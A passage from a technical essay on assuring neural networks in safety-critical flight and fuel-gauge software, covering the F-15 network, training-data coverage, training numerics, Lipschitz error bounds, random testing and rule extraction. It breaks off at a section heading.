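All four concern what the finished network does. Kurd and Kelly contrasted such product-based arguments with process-based ones, which rely on the developers having followed a set of procedures. They argued that a record of good procedure doesn't establish how the network will behave. A team could follow every planned step and still make the F-15's nozzle error, for example. Kurd and Kelly also criticised much of the existing work on network performance. Combining several differently trained networks can improve accuracy on a test set, but engineers still can't determine what function each network performs.

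Process evidence is easier to obtain, however, and some errors, such as a missing flight condition, are easier to find in the development records than in the network's weights. Kurd and Kelly accepted that the two kinds of argument may be closely linked. For instance, writing a network in a formal language might reduce the faults that programmers introduce. Their objection is strongest when a safety case relies on process evidence alone.

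Kurd and Kelly did not apply the criteria to a particular network. The F-15's pre-trained network is a useful test of the criteria because it is an ordinary multilayer network with a detailed specification.

Repeatability is the easiest criterion for the neural network to meet, because its weights are frozen and no new learning can spoil old results. However, Kurd and Kelly recognised that allowing learning during development but not in use gives up one of the main reasons for choosing a network.

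The network also meets the criterion on faulty inputs in a narrow sense, because the software resets values outside the specified range. But if a faulty sensor reports 20,000 feet when the aircraft is at 30,000, the reading is within range and does not count as a fault under Kurd and Kelly's definition. The network would supply derivatives for the wrong altitude. An assessor would need a broader definition to catch this.

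Limits on the output can prevent values outside a specified set, which satisfies part of the criterion on hazardous outputs. They can't detect a wrong value inside the set. In the earlier example, they wouldn't detect the derivative with the wrong sign if the limits for that derivative allow both signs.

The correct mapping is the hardest requirement to show. Kurd and Kelly held that engineers needed to analyse the network's internal structure as well as its outputs for chosen inputs. An ordinary multilayer network fails this standard because it spreads its behaviour across its weights in a way that people can't interpret. The standard may be too strict for the F-15, whose small networks approximate known functions and whose developers had a detailed simulation to supply correct answers. Testing every combination of 100 values per input takes a million runs with three inputs, which is practical,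 but ten billion with five. Dense testing would be good evidence of a correct mapping if engineers could also limit how much the output changes between test points.

Kurd and Kelly's own solution was a different kind of network. *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (2005) applies it to jet engine control, and *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) describes its design in detail. The network represents its knowledge as fuzzy rules, which use graded terms such as "fairly high" in place of sharp thresholds. Engineers can read the rules, carry out a hazard analysis on them and turn the results into constraints that the network must meet, including while it learns. The design makes a product-based argument possible, but a developer has to adopt it from the start, so it doesn't help a team that already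 has an ordinary multilayer network, as NASA did. The constraints can also reduce performance, a trade-off that Kurd and Kelly had named in 2003 as one of the main challenges.

### A current method for learned controllers

Hazard analysis for ordinary networks has since come to rely on testing the network's behaviour without interpreting its weights. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The original method attributes accidents to inadequate control as well as failed parts, so engineers look for control actions that would be dangerous in a particular situation even when every component works as designed.

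Senczyszyn and colleagues demonstrated their version on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They first defined the losses to prevent, such as injury to a person, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as flying within 0.25 metres of an obstacle. Because they could not divide the network into parts, they divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. For obstacle avoidance they then identified four kinds of unsafe action:

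1. The drone does not avoid an obstacle that it is approaching.
2. It makes an avoidance manoeuvre when there is no obstacle.
3. It starts the manoeuvre too late.
4. It does not turn strongly enough to keep a safe distance.

To find out when these occurred, they flew the drone past a simulated tree at increasing wind speeds. The drone succeeded in every run in still air and at 2.25 metres per second, in 95 per cent of runs at 4.5, in 55 per cent at 9 and in 40 per cent at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded in 90 per cent. They attributed the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength, and concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second with obstacles that did not vary in size.

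The evidence for that limit is weak. At twenty runs per condition, a 95 per cent success rate means one failure, which is statistically consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 25 per cent. Even in still air, where its success rate was 100 per cent, the drone came closer to the tree than the minimum distance. The team had defined this as a hazard, although no collision followed. Senczyszyn and colleagues then added a penalty for flying too close and carried out further training in stronger winds, but did not report the results.

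Like the analyses of the 2000s, the method can't guarantee to find every hazard. It finds only correlations between failures and conditions such as wind, so Kurd and Kelly would probably not have accepted it as proof of a correct mapping. The method's advantage over the F-15 specification is that the hazard analysis feeds back into the requirements. The F-15's operating limits came largely from the range of the training data, whereas the drone's wind limit came from observing where the drone began to fail.

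## Checking the training data, the training and the arithmetic

Once the requirements are written, engineers train the network and check the result before connecting it to other software. Reading the code is not enough, because training is a long numerical calculation that can finish without an error message and still produce useless weights. Mackall, Schumann and a third colleague described checks on the data and training of a pre-trained network in their 2002 guide, and Schumann added an appendix on how the arithmetic can go wrong.

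### Coverage of the training data

Training data must cover the whole region in which the network will operate. Checking the range of each input separately doesn't establish this. A data set might include every speed up to Mach 1.6 and every angle of attack up to 20 degrees, but have steep angles only from slow flight. Both ranges look complete, but the network has no training examples of steep angles at high speed and will still return a number there. To find such gaps, an engineer can divide each input's range into bands and count the records in every combination. With ten bands per input, three inputs give 1,000 combinations and five give 100,000.

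The F-15's 34 training sets were to hold roughly 500 to 100,000 records each. Most of that difference could come from the number of inputs, so the largest sets may not cover each input much more thoroughly than the smallest. On an even grid, 500 records over three inputs gives about eight values per input, and 100,000 records over five inputs gives ten. Ten altitudes between 5,000 and 50,000 feet are 5,000 feet apart. Eight speeds between Mach 0.2 and 1.6 are 0.2 apart, so only the records at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 would describe the region around the speed of sound, where an aircraft's behaviour changes quickly. A sensible data set has extra records in such regions.

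Counting the training records can't reveal that an input is missing. The F-15 had nozzles that could redirect the engines' thrust, but the training data left out the effects of doing so. To avoid such omissions, Mackall and colleagues wanted people with a good understanding of aeronautics to choose the inputs for each coefficient. They also warned against redundant records, which slow training without adding information.

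### Test points between the training points

The guide includes samples of the training data and the separate test data for one stability coefficient. The table shows some of these samples, for Mach 0.2 and an angle of attack of −4 degrees.

| Sideslip angle (degrees) | Coefficient in the training set | Coefficient in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | | 0.000185 |
| 2 | 0.000371 | |
| 3.5 | | 0.000650 |
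| 5 | 0.000930 | |
| 6.25 | | −0.000415 |
| 7.5 | −0.001758 | |
| 8.75 | | −0.003103 |
| 10 | −0.004445 | |

The test points lie halfway between the training points, where a network with too many weights can swing widely. The average error can hide such a swing. The full sample has eight test points at this angle of attack, and the coefficient varies over a range of about 0.008. Suppose a network is wrong by 0.0001 at seven of the points, but gives 0.0016 at 6.25 degrees when the correct value is about −0.0004. The average error is then about 4 per cent of the range, while the error at 6.25 degrees is 25 per cent. If the test set had 1,000 points and the network were wrong by 0.0001 at the other 999, the average would fall to about 1.3 per cent and the bad point would barely affect it. Engineers therefore need the largest error and its location as well as the average.

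The sample test set is also weak because each test value in the table is almost exactly the average of the training values on either side. The average of 0.000930 and −0.001758, for example, is −0.000414, and the test value is −0.000415. The test therefore shows whether the network's output varies smoothly between the training points, but it adds no new information about the aircraft. If the real coefficient had a sharp peak at 6 degrees of sideslip, both sets would miss it. Mackall and colleagues saw an advantage in using a detailed simulation of the aircraft to supply extensive data for training and testing. This helps in checking the network against the simulation, but checking the simulation itself requires separate measurements.

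A test set can also lose its independence through use. If engineers try twenty networks and keep the one with the smallest test error, they have fitted their choice to the test set, and that error is likely to understate the network's error on new data. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) separates three sets of data. Developers fit the network to the training data, tune it with "validation data" and evaluate the finished version on the test data. The term "validation data" is misleading, because this tuning is part of development and isn't validation in the usual sense.

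### The number of weights and the number of records

Mackall and colleagues knew of no simple way to find the right number of weights in advance, so developers choose it by trial and error. A large error on both the training and test sets suggests that the network is too small or that training failed. A small training error with a large test error suggests too many weights or too little data.

For the amount of data, the guide has a rule:

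N > W/e

N is the number of training patterns (records), W the number of weights and e the allowed error. The inequality sign in the printed formula is reversed; the accompanying example, 100 patterns per weight for an error of 1 per cent, shows the correct direction.

A network with five inputs feeding ten hidden neurons, which feed one output, has 5 × 10 = 50 weights into the hidden layer and 10 into the output, or 60 in all. The rule requires more than 6,000 patterns for an error of 1 per cent and more than 1,200 for 5 per cent. Most networks also give each neuron a bias, an adjustable constant added to its weighted sum. Counting the eleven biases raises the total to 71 and the requirements to 7,100 and 1,420.

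The F-15's largest training sets easily meet the rule, since 100,000 records would be enough for 1,000 weights at 1 per cent. The smallest sets are more doubtful, because 500 records support only 25 weights at 5 per cent and five weights at 1 per cent. For a network with three inputs, 25 weights allow about six hidden neurons, and five allow only one. The sample specification doesn't give the number of weights in each network, so a reviewer could not apply the rule from that document alone.

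### Where the rule comes from

The guide gives no source for the rule, but it has the form of a result by Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*. They asked how many examples a network needs before its performance in training is a reliable guide to its performance on new cases. They proved that the following number is enough, where n is the number of neurons that compute something:

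number of examples ≥ (32W/e) × ln(32n/e)

If a network trained on that many examples gets at most a fraction e/2 of them wrong, it will almost certainly get at most a fraction e of future examples wrong. For the network with 71 weights and biases and eleven computing neurons, the formula gives about 2.4 million examples at an error of 1 per cent, more than 300 times as many as the short rule. Baum and Haussler considered the constant 32 an overestimate and were unsure whether the logarithm was necessary. Dropping both leaves W/e. They noted that this agreed with an existing rule of thumb, ten examples per weight for 90 per cent accuracy, which seemed to work fairly well in practice.

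The proof depends on assumptions that don't hold for the F-15. It concerns networks of threshold neurons that give yes-or-no answers, and Baum and Haussler only conjectured that similar results held for smooth activation functions. In the proof, e is the share of answers that are wrong, whereas an error of 1 per cent in a pitching-moment derivative is the distance between the network's number and the correct one. The proof also assumes that developers draw the training examples at random from the same source as the future cases. But wind-tunnel data usually follow a planned series of settings, and an aircraft with a jammed stabilator meets conditions that are rare in normal flight. Even where the assumptions hold, the result doesn't show which cases the network gets wrong. A network that is wrong in 1 per cent of cases could be wrong every time the aircraft flies close to the speed of sound.

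The rule is a poor requirement for today's much larger networks. Engineers commonly train image-recognition networks with about 25 million weights on roughly a million labelled pictures. At 1 per cent error the rule would require 2.5 billion pictures, yet these networks often work well on new pictures of the same kind. Their success is consistent with the theory, because Baum and Haussler also proved that with far fewer than W/e examples a learning algorithm will sometimes fail for some possible sources of data, and ordinary pictures need not be such a source. Researchers later found that the size of the weights can matter more than their number, which helps to explain why methods that keep weights small improve performance on new data.

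For a network as small as the F-15's, it is still reasonable to use W/e to decide when to ask for more data. Measured errors on independent data are better evidence of the network's quality, because a network can fail the W/e check and still be good, and passing is only weak evidence that it is good.

### What happens in a training step

In gradient descent, short steps can take too long to reach the minimum, and long ones can jump back and forth across it. Newton's method also uses the curvature of the error, or how quickly the slope is changing, to estimate how far away the minimum is. It is fast close to a minimum but can move in the wrong direction elsewhere.

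The F-15's developers used the Levenberg-Marquardt method, which combines the two:

new weights = old weights − (H + λI)⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient, a list of the slopes of the error with respect to each weight. H is the Hessian, a square table of curvatures, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The algorithm adjusts the number λ as it runs.

With a single weight w, the step is −g/(H + λ). If the error is (w − 3)² and training starts at w = 0, the slope g is −6 and the curvature H is 2. When λ is 1,000, w moves by 0.006, a small step like those of gradient descent. When λ is 10, w moves by 0.5. When λ is zero, w moves by 3 and reaches the minimum exactly, as in Newton's method.

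The algorithm starts with a large λ and adjusts it so that every step reduces the error. In the record of a successful training run, the error falls steadily and λ shrinks towards zero. If λ stays large and the error hardly changes, an engineer should suspect that training is stuck. The method suits networks of moderate size because H grows with the square of the number of weights, from 3,600 entries for 60 weights to more than 600 trillion for 25 million.

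A good start does not guarantee a good finish. Schumann illustrated this with Rosenbrock's function, a standard test for such algorithms:

f(x, y) = 100(y − x²)² + (1 − x)²

The function's only minimum is at x = 1, y = 1, at the bottom of a long curved valley. Schumann compared three search algorithms from the same starting point. One followed the valley to the minimum in a few steps. Another made reasonable progress at first, then took shorter and shorter steps and stopped far from the minimum. The third suddenly diverged. This function is smooth and has two variables, whereas the network in the earlier example has 60.

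Neurons can also stop learning when their weighted sum reaches a range where the activation function is nearly flat. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but only about 0.0002 when the weighted sum is 5, so corrections to the neuron's incoming weights are about 5,500 times smaller than at zero. If many neurons are in this state, the error levels off as if training were complete.

### Deciding when to stop

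Training software needs a rule for stopping, and each of the common ones can stop it at the wrong moment.

| Training stops when | How the rule can mislead |
|---|---|
| The error falls below a set value | If the correct outputs are tiny, an untrained network may already meet it |
| The gradient is close to zero | The result depends on the units of measurement, and flat areas also have a small gradient |
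| The gradient is small relative to the error and the weights | Units no longer matter, but rounding can spoil the calculation when the error is almost zero |
| The weights hardly change from one round to the next | This also happens when the algorithm is stuck |
| A set number of rounds has passed | The algorithm may still be far from a minimum |

Schumann found no rule that suits every case and recommended checking afterwards why training stopped. At a minimum of the error, every slope is close to zero and the error curves upwards in all directions. Engineers can test for upward curvature with the Hessian, although this takes a lot of computation for large networks. The test rules out a point where the error levels off before falling again, but it can't distinguish a local minimum from the lowest one. If several training runs from different starting weights end with similar errors, a poor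 local minimum is less likely, though still possible.

These checks test only whether the algorithm finished its calculation. A network can reach a perfect minimum on the training data and still be overtrained, meaning it has fitted the noise or gaps in those data. Schumann left overtraining out of the appendix. A common protection is to monitor the error on separate tuning data and stop training when that error begins to rise, even if the training error is still falling.

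### Scaling the inputs and outputs

The F-15's network took altitudes up to 50,000 feet and Mach numbers up to 1.6 as inputs. If the training software used these numbers directly, altitude would far outweigh speed in the weighted sums. Engineers therefore rescale the inputs, for example so that each runs from 0 to 1 over its permitted range. An altitude of 20,000 feet becomes (20,000 − 5,000)/45,000, or about 0.33, and Mach 0.9 becomes 0.5. Another common method subtracts each input's average and divides by its standard deviation.

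Outputs need the same treatment. Schumann described a first attempt at training on data for the F-15 in which the software reported success after only 100 rounds. By default, it stopped when the sum of the squared errors fell below 0.001. The correct outputs were so small that the network could meet this limit without learning the function.

The guide's sample data show how easily this can happen. The fifteen training records have coefficients between about −0.007 and 0.007. If a network always outputs zero, its total squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients, about 0.0002. This useless network passes with a fifth of the permitted error. If engineers multiplied the coefficients by 1,000 before training, the same network would have a total squared error of about 225 and fail. A simple check is to compare the trained network with one that always returns the average output. If the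 two have similar errors, training has achieved almost nothing.

Rescaling can introduce faults. The flight software has to apply the same scaling factors as the training software and convert the outputs back to their original units. Unlike Newton's method, gradient descent moves in a different direction when the scale of an input changes, so a team that alters the scaling has to repeat its checks on the training.

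### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

Sensitivity analysis measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. The engineer calculates the slope of each output with respect to each input at many points and looks for sudden changes. High sensitivity can make a controller unstable or its response rough, because a small sensor error produces a large change in the output.

In the table of sample data, the coefficient rises by about 0.0002 per degree between 2 and 5 degrees of sideslip, then falls by about 0.001 per degree between 5 and 7.5 degrees. An engineer would want to look closely at 5 degrees, where the slope changes sign and becomes more than five times as steep. The airflow might really change there, or someone might have recorded a value incorrectly, but the engineer can't tell which from this analysis.

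Schumann trained a small network on 656 evenly spaced records of a surface with two gently sloping areas and a steep transition between them, such as an aircraft might show as it passes the speed of sound. As expected, the network's sensitivity was low in the gentle areas and high in the transition. Schumann suggested spacing test points widely where the sensitivity is low and closely where it is high. This saves a great deal of testing, but it relies on the network having no abrupt change between two points, which measuring the sensitivity at the points themselves doesn't prove.

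### Conditioning of the training problem

Conditioning concerns the weights rather than the inputs. Near a minimum, the error may rise steeply when one weight changes and hardly at all when another does. The condition number is the ratio of the error surface's greatest curvature to its smallest, over all directions. A value close to 1 means the error rises about equally in every direction, and a large value means the minimum lies in a long, narrow valley.

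Suppose two weights are at distances a and b from their best values and the error is 50a² + ½b². The curvatures are 100 and 1, so the condition number is 100. If the learning rate in gradient descent is above 0.02, a grows at every step and training diverges. At 0.01, a falls to zero in one step, but b shrinks by 1 per cent per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to 1 per cent of its starting value. With a condition number of 1, a single step could reach the minimum.

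Bad scaling is one cause of bad conditioning. Schumann considered a network with one hidden neuron that has to learn the simplest possible task, returning its input unchanged:

y = v tanh(wx)

Tanh is nearly straight only around zero, so w must be small enough to keep wx in that region, and v must be large enough to restore the size of the output. For inputs up to 1 and an error limit of 0.001, w must be about 0.055 and v about 18. For inputs up to 100 with the same limit, w must be about 0.000055 and v about 18,000. Adding 0.0001 to w then changes the output for an input of 100 by more than 180, while adding 0.0001 to v changes it by less than a millionth, so no single step size suits both weights. Schumann found that training on the wider range of inputs was extremely slow, if it converged at all.

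Calculating the condition number exactly takes a lot of computing, so Schumann offered estimates that need less. The simplest gives only a lower limit, so a large estimate confirms that the problem is ill-conditioned, but a small one doesn't rule this out. A well-conditioned problem is easy to solve, but its data may still be wrong, because a network learns wrong data as readily as correct data.

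### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in single precision and sixteen in double precision. Rounding is usually harmless, but it can cause problems when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers, because the digits they share cancel out and most of what remains may be rounding error.

Schumann pointed out that cancellation can end training too soon. The training error depends on the difference between the desired and actual outputs. Suppose the desired output is 20,000,001 and the network gives 20,000,000. In single precision a computer stores both as 20,000,000, so it calculates an error of zero and stops training. In double precision the same thing happens with numbers around 10¹⁶. The F-15's derivatives were far too small for this fault, but it could occur in a network that handles large distances in small units. Scaling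 the outputs would help only if the program did it before losing the digits.

Rounding can also turn a step in the wrong direction, so that the algorithm oscillates or diverges. Engineers look for such faults by examining each subtraction and division in the training code. They can also repeat the training in higher precision, where a very different result would suggest a rounding problem. Similar results show only that rounding was probably not important for that data set.

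The mathematical functions supplied with a computer may be inaccurate too. Some programs calculate the exponential function by adding a series of terms, which works well for small inputs. Eleven terms of the usual series give e¹ correctly to seven decimal places, but they give only 58 per cent of e¹⁰. Schumann had encountered this kind of problem in the software library of a programmable Lego brick. It matters for the F-15 because the specification called for a digital approximation to tanh, which programs often calculate from exponentials. Engineers have to compare the approximation with accurate values for every weighted sum the network can produce.

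### Limits on inputs and outputs

Clipping replaces an output outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. If a coefficient has an upper limit of 0.01 and the network returns 0.02, the rest of the system receives 0.01. Mackall and colleagues recommended testing the clipped points and the points around them to make sure that no neighbouring output exceeds the limit.

Clipping makes the system more predictable but doesn't correct the network. If the right value in this example were −0.007, an output of 0.01 would still be badly wrong. Clipping can also make the network look more accurate in tests than it is, because the clipped output has a smaller error than the original. Engineers should therefore record the network's outputs before clipping and count how often clipping occurs. Frequent clipping means that either the network is poor or the limits are wrong.

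Limits on inputs can also be wrong. Schumann noted that aircraft may operate in places below sea level, such as Death Valley in California. The lowest ground there is 282 feet below sea level, so the seemingly reasonable requirement that altitude is never negative would exclude valid readings. Resetting a reading of −200 feet to zero would probably change the aerodynamic values very little, but if the software treated the reading as a sensor fault, it might switch off a working system close to the ground. Testing against the specification would not reveal the mistake, because the software would be doing what the specification required, so someone has to compare the limit with the places where the aircraft will fly.

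The lower altitude limit for the F-15's network was 5,000 feet, well above NASA's runway at Dryden, which is at about 2,300 feet. That was acceptable for an experiment that excluded take-off and landing, but a team that reused the network in another aircraft would have to reconsider the limit and check the units of every input. Schumann's example of a units error was the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost after one program supplied data in different units from those another required.

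### What aviation guidance now requires

Regulators now treat the data and the training as part of the evidence for approving a system. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency suggested that authorities ask developers, among other things, how they selected, labelled and protected the data, and whether the data are representative (EASA, 2026). The developer also has to show that the network is robust and that it generalises, meaning that it performs well on inputs that were not in the training set. The evidence should cover normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and its extent should depend on the safety risk.

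EASA published proposed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, they cover supervised learning, the kind used for the F-15's pre-trained network, and unsupervised learning, in which the data come without correct answers. Reinforcement learning and generative AI are to follow.

Agogino and colleagues, including Schumann, concentrated on the same kind of network as the 2002 guide, a feedforward network that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. They wanted the data to be at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate. This list is more demanding than the earlier advice in one respect. A set of wind-tunnel values for the wrong engine nozzles could be large, cover the whole flight envelope and satisfy N > W/e, but it would fail on relevance or accuracy.

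The NASA report doesn't specify how much evidence is sufficient for a given level of risk, and EASA's conference paper has no equivalent of the W/e rule. According to slides from EASA's research project on approving machine learning, developers often fail to address whether their data are complete and representative, and few tools exist for checking this. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also notes that EASA sets objectives for developers but provides no regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them.

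This gap is more serious for some networks than for others. The small networks on the F-15 had three to five inputs with known ranges, so an engineer could largely show that the data were complete by counting the records in each combination of speed, altitude and angle. A network that identifies runways in camera images takes thousands of pixels as inputs, and no one can list all their combinations. Its developer instead has to list conditions such as weather, time of day and type of runway, and then argue that the list leaves out nothing important.

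## Bounding the output of a fixed network and extracting its rules

Testing a network at chosen points, or measuring its sensitivity there, doesn't show what it does between those points. For networks with fixed weights, researchers in the 2000s tried to solve this problem either by calculating a limit on the error at every permitted input or by translating the network into rules that a reviewer could read.

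### A limit on the error between test points

Radoslaw Zakrzewski developed the first approach at Goodrich, an aerospace manufacturer, for aircraft fuel gauges. Gauge software traditionally stores the answers for a grid of input values in a look-up table and interpolates between them. The table becomes very large as the number of inputs grows. With five inputs and 20 values for each, it has 3.2 million entries, whereas a network with five inputs and ten hidden neurons has 71 weights and biases.

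To check that a network could safely replace a table, Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, measured the error on a uniform grid of test points and then calculated how much it could grow between them. The calculation needs a Lipschitz constant for each function, an upper limit on how fast its output can change. If K is a Lipschitz constant of the function f, then for any two inputs u and v:

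|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ K × (distance between u and v)

Suppose a road never rises or falls by more than 10 centimetres per metre, and a surveyor has measured its height every 20 metres. Every point on the road is within 10 metres of a measurement, so its height is within one metre of the nearest measured height.

The same reasoning works for a network f and a table φ. Take any input x and its nearest grid point g, and let d be the largest distance that any input can be from the grid. Between g and x, the network's output changes by at most K_f × d and the table's by at most K_φ × d. In the worst case the two change in opposite directions, so the error grows by the sum of these amounts:

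largest error anywhere ≤ largest error on the grid + (K_f + K_φ) × d

If the largest error on the grid is 0.03, the constants add up to 2, and d is 0.025, the error can't exceed 0.08 anywhere in the permitted range.

### How many test points the limit needs

Suppose the two constants add up to 2, and engineers scale every input to run from 0 to 1 and allow 0.05 for growth between grid points. The distance d can then be at most 0.025. The centre of a cell is the point furthest from its nearest grid point, at a distance of h√n/2, where h is the spacing and n the number of inputs. With four inputs this distance equals h, so the spacing is 0.025 and each input needs 41 values. With five inputs the spacing must be slightly smaller, and each input needs 46 values.

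The table shows how quickly the total rises. The times assume 20 million evaluations a second, the rate that *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets* (Zakrzewski, 2004) uses for a 2 GHz computer.

| Inputs | Values per input | Test points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 46,656 | Almost none |
| 4 | 41 | 2.8 million | 0.14 seconds |
| 5 | 46 | 206 million | 10 seconds |
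| 6 | 50 | 15.6 billion | 13 minutes |
| 8 | 58 | 128 trillion | 74 days |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only one or two more inputs in the same time. Halving the allowance to 0.025 roughly doubles the number of values per input, which multiplies the number of points by about 15 for four inputs and about 30 for five.

Zakrzewski's fuel-gauging grids typically had one million to ten million points. Such grids would also have been practical for the F-15's small pre-trained networks, which had three to five inputs each, but not for a single network with all eight inputs.

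### Finding the constants

For a network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, an engineer can calculate a Lipschitz constant directly from the weights. Zakrzewski's patent *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, granted in October 2002, gives several formulas for this.

1. For each hidden neuron, square its incoming weights, add the squares and take the square root.
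2. Multiply the result by the size of the neuron's output weight, ignoring its sign.
3. Add up the results for all the hidden neurons.

A neuron with incoming weights of 3 and 4 and an output weight of 0.2 contributes 5 × 0.2 = 1. A second neuron with incoming weights of 6 and 8 and an output weight of 0.05 contributes 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the constant for a network with these two neurons is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

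This figure is usually too high because it assumes that every neuron is steepest at the same input and that all of them push the output in the same direction. The error limit is still valid, but engineers end up using a finer grid than the network requires. Zakrzewski pointed out that most neurons are far from their steepest within one small cell, so a constant calculated separately for each cell can be much lower. This would help with an aircraft's derivatives, which change steeply near the speed of sound and gently elsewhere.

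Adding the two constants is also pessimistic, because a well-trained network rises where the table rises, so most of the change cancels out. The patent therefore includes a tighter calculation based on the slopes of both functions at the corners of each cell. If the network's slope is 1.02 and the table's is 1.00, the error has a slope of only 0.02, compared with the 2.02 that the simple method assumes. The calculation then adds an allowance for how much the slopes can change inside the cell. The test grid has to line up with the table's grid because the slope of an interpolated table changes suddenly where its cells meet.

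Networks with many layers are harder to bound. Engineers can find a constant for each layer and multiply the constants together, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, and no practical grid is fine enough for that. According to Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, finding the exact constant of a network is NP-hard in general, which means that every known method can become impossibly slow as networks grow. Engineers therefore have to rely on upper limits for the constant.

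Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, extended the technique to multilayer networks built from polynomials, again as replacements for look-up tables. A polynomial with squares or higher powers gets steeper without limit as its inputs grow, so it has a Lipschitz constant only within a restricted range of inputs. Hull and colleagues based a software tool on these methods. In 2002 the Federal Aviation Administration was qualifying the tool, which would let developers rely on its results instead of a manual check.

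### What the limit depends on

Zakrzewski argued that approving a frozen network should be no harder than approving a look-up table, since the two are equally repeatable. The main difference is that an interpolated value always lies between the stored values around it, while a network's output between two points could be higher or lower than its outputs at both. The limit on the error removes this difference. The method also doesn't require evidence about how the developers trained the network.

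The method shows only that the network matches its reference function, so the argument depends on having a correct table. Comparing the network with a table based on the same data would not have revealed the F-15's nozzle error. The reference must also have a value at every point of the grid. Wind-tunnel measurements don't provide this until someone has turned them into an interpolated table or a simulation, and that step needs its own checks.

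The inputs must stay within the range the grid covers. Zakrzewski assumed the software would reset any input outside that range to a nearby permitted value, as the F-15's specification also required. The weights must also stay frozen, because a single learning step can change both the error on the grid and the network's constant. This excludes the F-15's learning networks, but not the systems the industry later expected to be approved first. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), the work of a group that included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and Zakrzewski, concluded that the first uses of machine learning in commercial aviation would be limited to systems that do not learn in service.

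A fuel gauge that combines several sensors is harder to check, because no table gives the correct answer for each set of noisy readings. Zakrzewski started from the state of the tank, such as its tilt, fuel height and temperature. A simulation calculated the true amount of fuel and the expected sensor readings, and the network estimated the fuel from those readings. The grid covered the possible states of the tank. Sensor noise can add an error as large as the network's constant times the size of the noise, and a finer grid can't reduce this error. With a constant of 1.5 and noise of up to 0.02, for example, the engineer has to add 0.03 to the limit.

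The calculation also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round, both when running the network and when checking it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a related check that uses Lipschitz constants to establish that small changes in the input can't change a network's answer. Murray found that the caution built into such a check does not cover rounding errors. In a network with 71 weights, the effect of rounding would normally be tiny beside an allowance of 0.05, but a guarantee has to account for it.

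### Random samples for networks with more inputs

Zakrzewski recognised that the grid method suits only networks with few inputs. With only 21 values per input, checking a network with ten inputs would take almost ten days, and checking one with twenty would take more than 400 billion years. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, therefore proposed testing the network at random points, because the number of points needed doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

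Suppose the network's error is too large for a share p of all inputs. The chance that M random tests all miss those inputs is (1 − p)^M. To keep this chance at or below one in a million whenever p is one in a million or more, engineers need about 13.8 million tests with no failures. A standard formula that also allows for some failed tests would require 6.9 trillion. Zakrzewski got the lower number by counting any failed test as a failure of the whole set.

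Civil aviation often requires a failure probability of one in a billion, which raises the number of tests to 13.8 billion. At 20 million tests a second, this takes about 12 minutes, but the reference function may be much slower to calculate than the network. Zakrzewski considered testing to one in a million feasible, but thought one in a billion was not always achievable.

A network can pass this test and still have a dangerous fault. A faulty region that spans 3 per cent of the range of each of five inputs fills only about one part in 41 million of the input space, so 13.8 million random points have about a 70 per cent chance of all missing it. An aircraft in steady cruise could stay inside that region for hours. Engineers can reduce this risk by drawing more samples from the conditions in which the aircraft spends most time, but they must then know what those conditions are, including after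 a failure. The grid method doesn't have this weakness, so it is the better choice when there are few enough inputs to make it practical.

### Turning a network into rules

Engineers can bound a network's error only if they have a trusted function to compare the network with. The first-generation F-15 system also contained the Dynamic Cell Structure, which learned corrections in flight and had no such function. Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004), in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, tried to turn what it had learned into readable if-then rules.

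After training, their algorithm builds one rule for each node, to describe the inputs that are closer to that node than to any other.

1. It collects all the training records for which that node was the closest.
2. For each input, it finds the lowest and highest values among these records.
3. It joins the resulting ranges with "and" to form the "if" part of the rule.
4. It takes the "then" part from the outputs in the same records, as a category or as a range of values.

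Darrah and colleagues first tested the method on a standard set of measurements of 150 iris flowers from three species. One of the rules classifies a flower as Virginica if its sepal length, sepal width, petal length and petal width each fall within a given range. The researchers divided the flowers into five groups of 30, trained the network on four groups and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test set. The rules and the network gave the same answer for 82 per cent of the flowers. This figure measures how well the rules describe the network, not how often either identified the species correctly.

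They then trained five networks on data from an F-15 simulator at West Virginia University, with seven inputs and 26 outputs in all. One of the resulting rules applies when the aircraft is:

- flying at Mach 0.774 to 0.789
- at an altitude of 19,860 to 20,264 feet
- at an angle of attack of 1.83 to 2.14 degrees
- with almost no sideslip.

Under these conditions, the rule puts one of the pitching-moment derivatives between 0.406 and 0.478. Darrah and colleagues had not yet measured how accurate the flight rules were, so the 82 per cent comes from a much simpler task.

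### What a reviewer can learn from the rules

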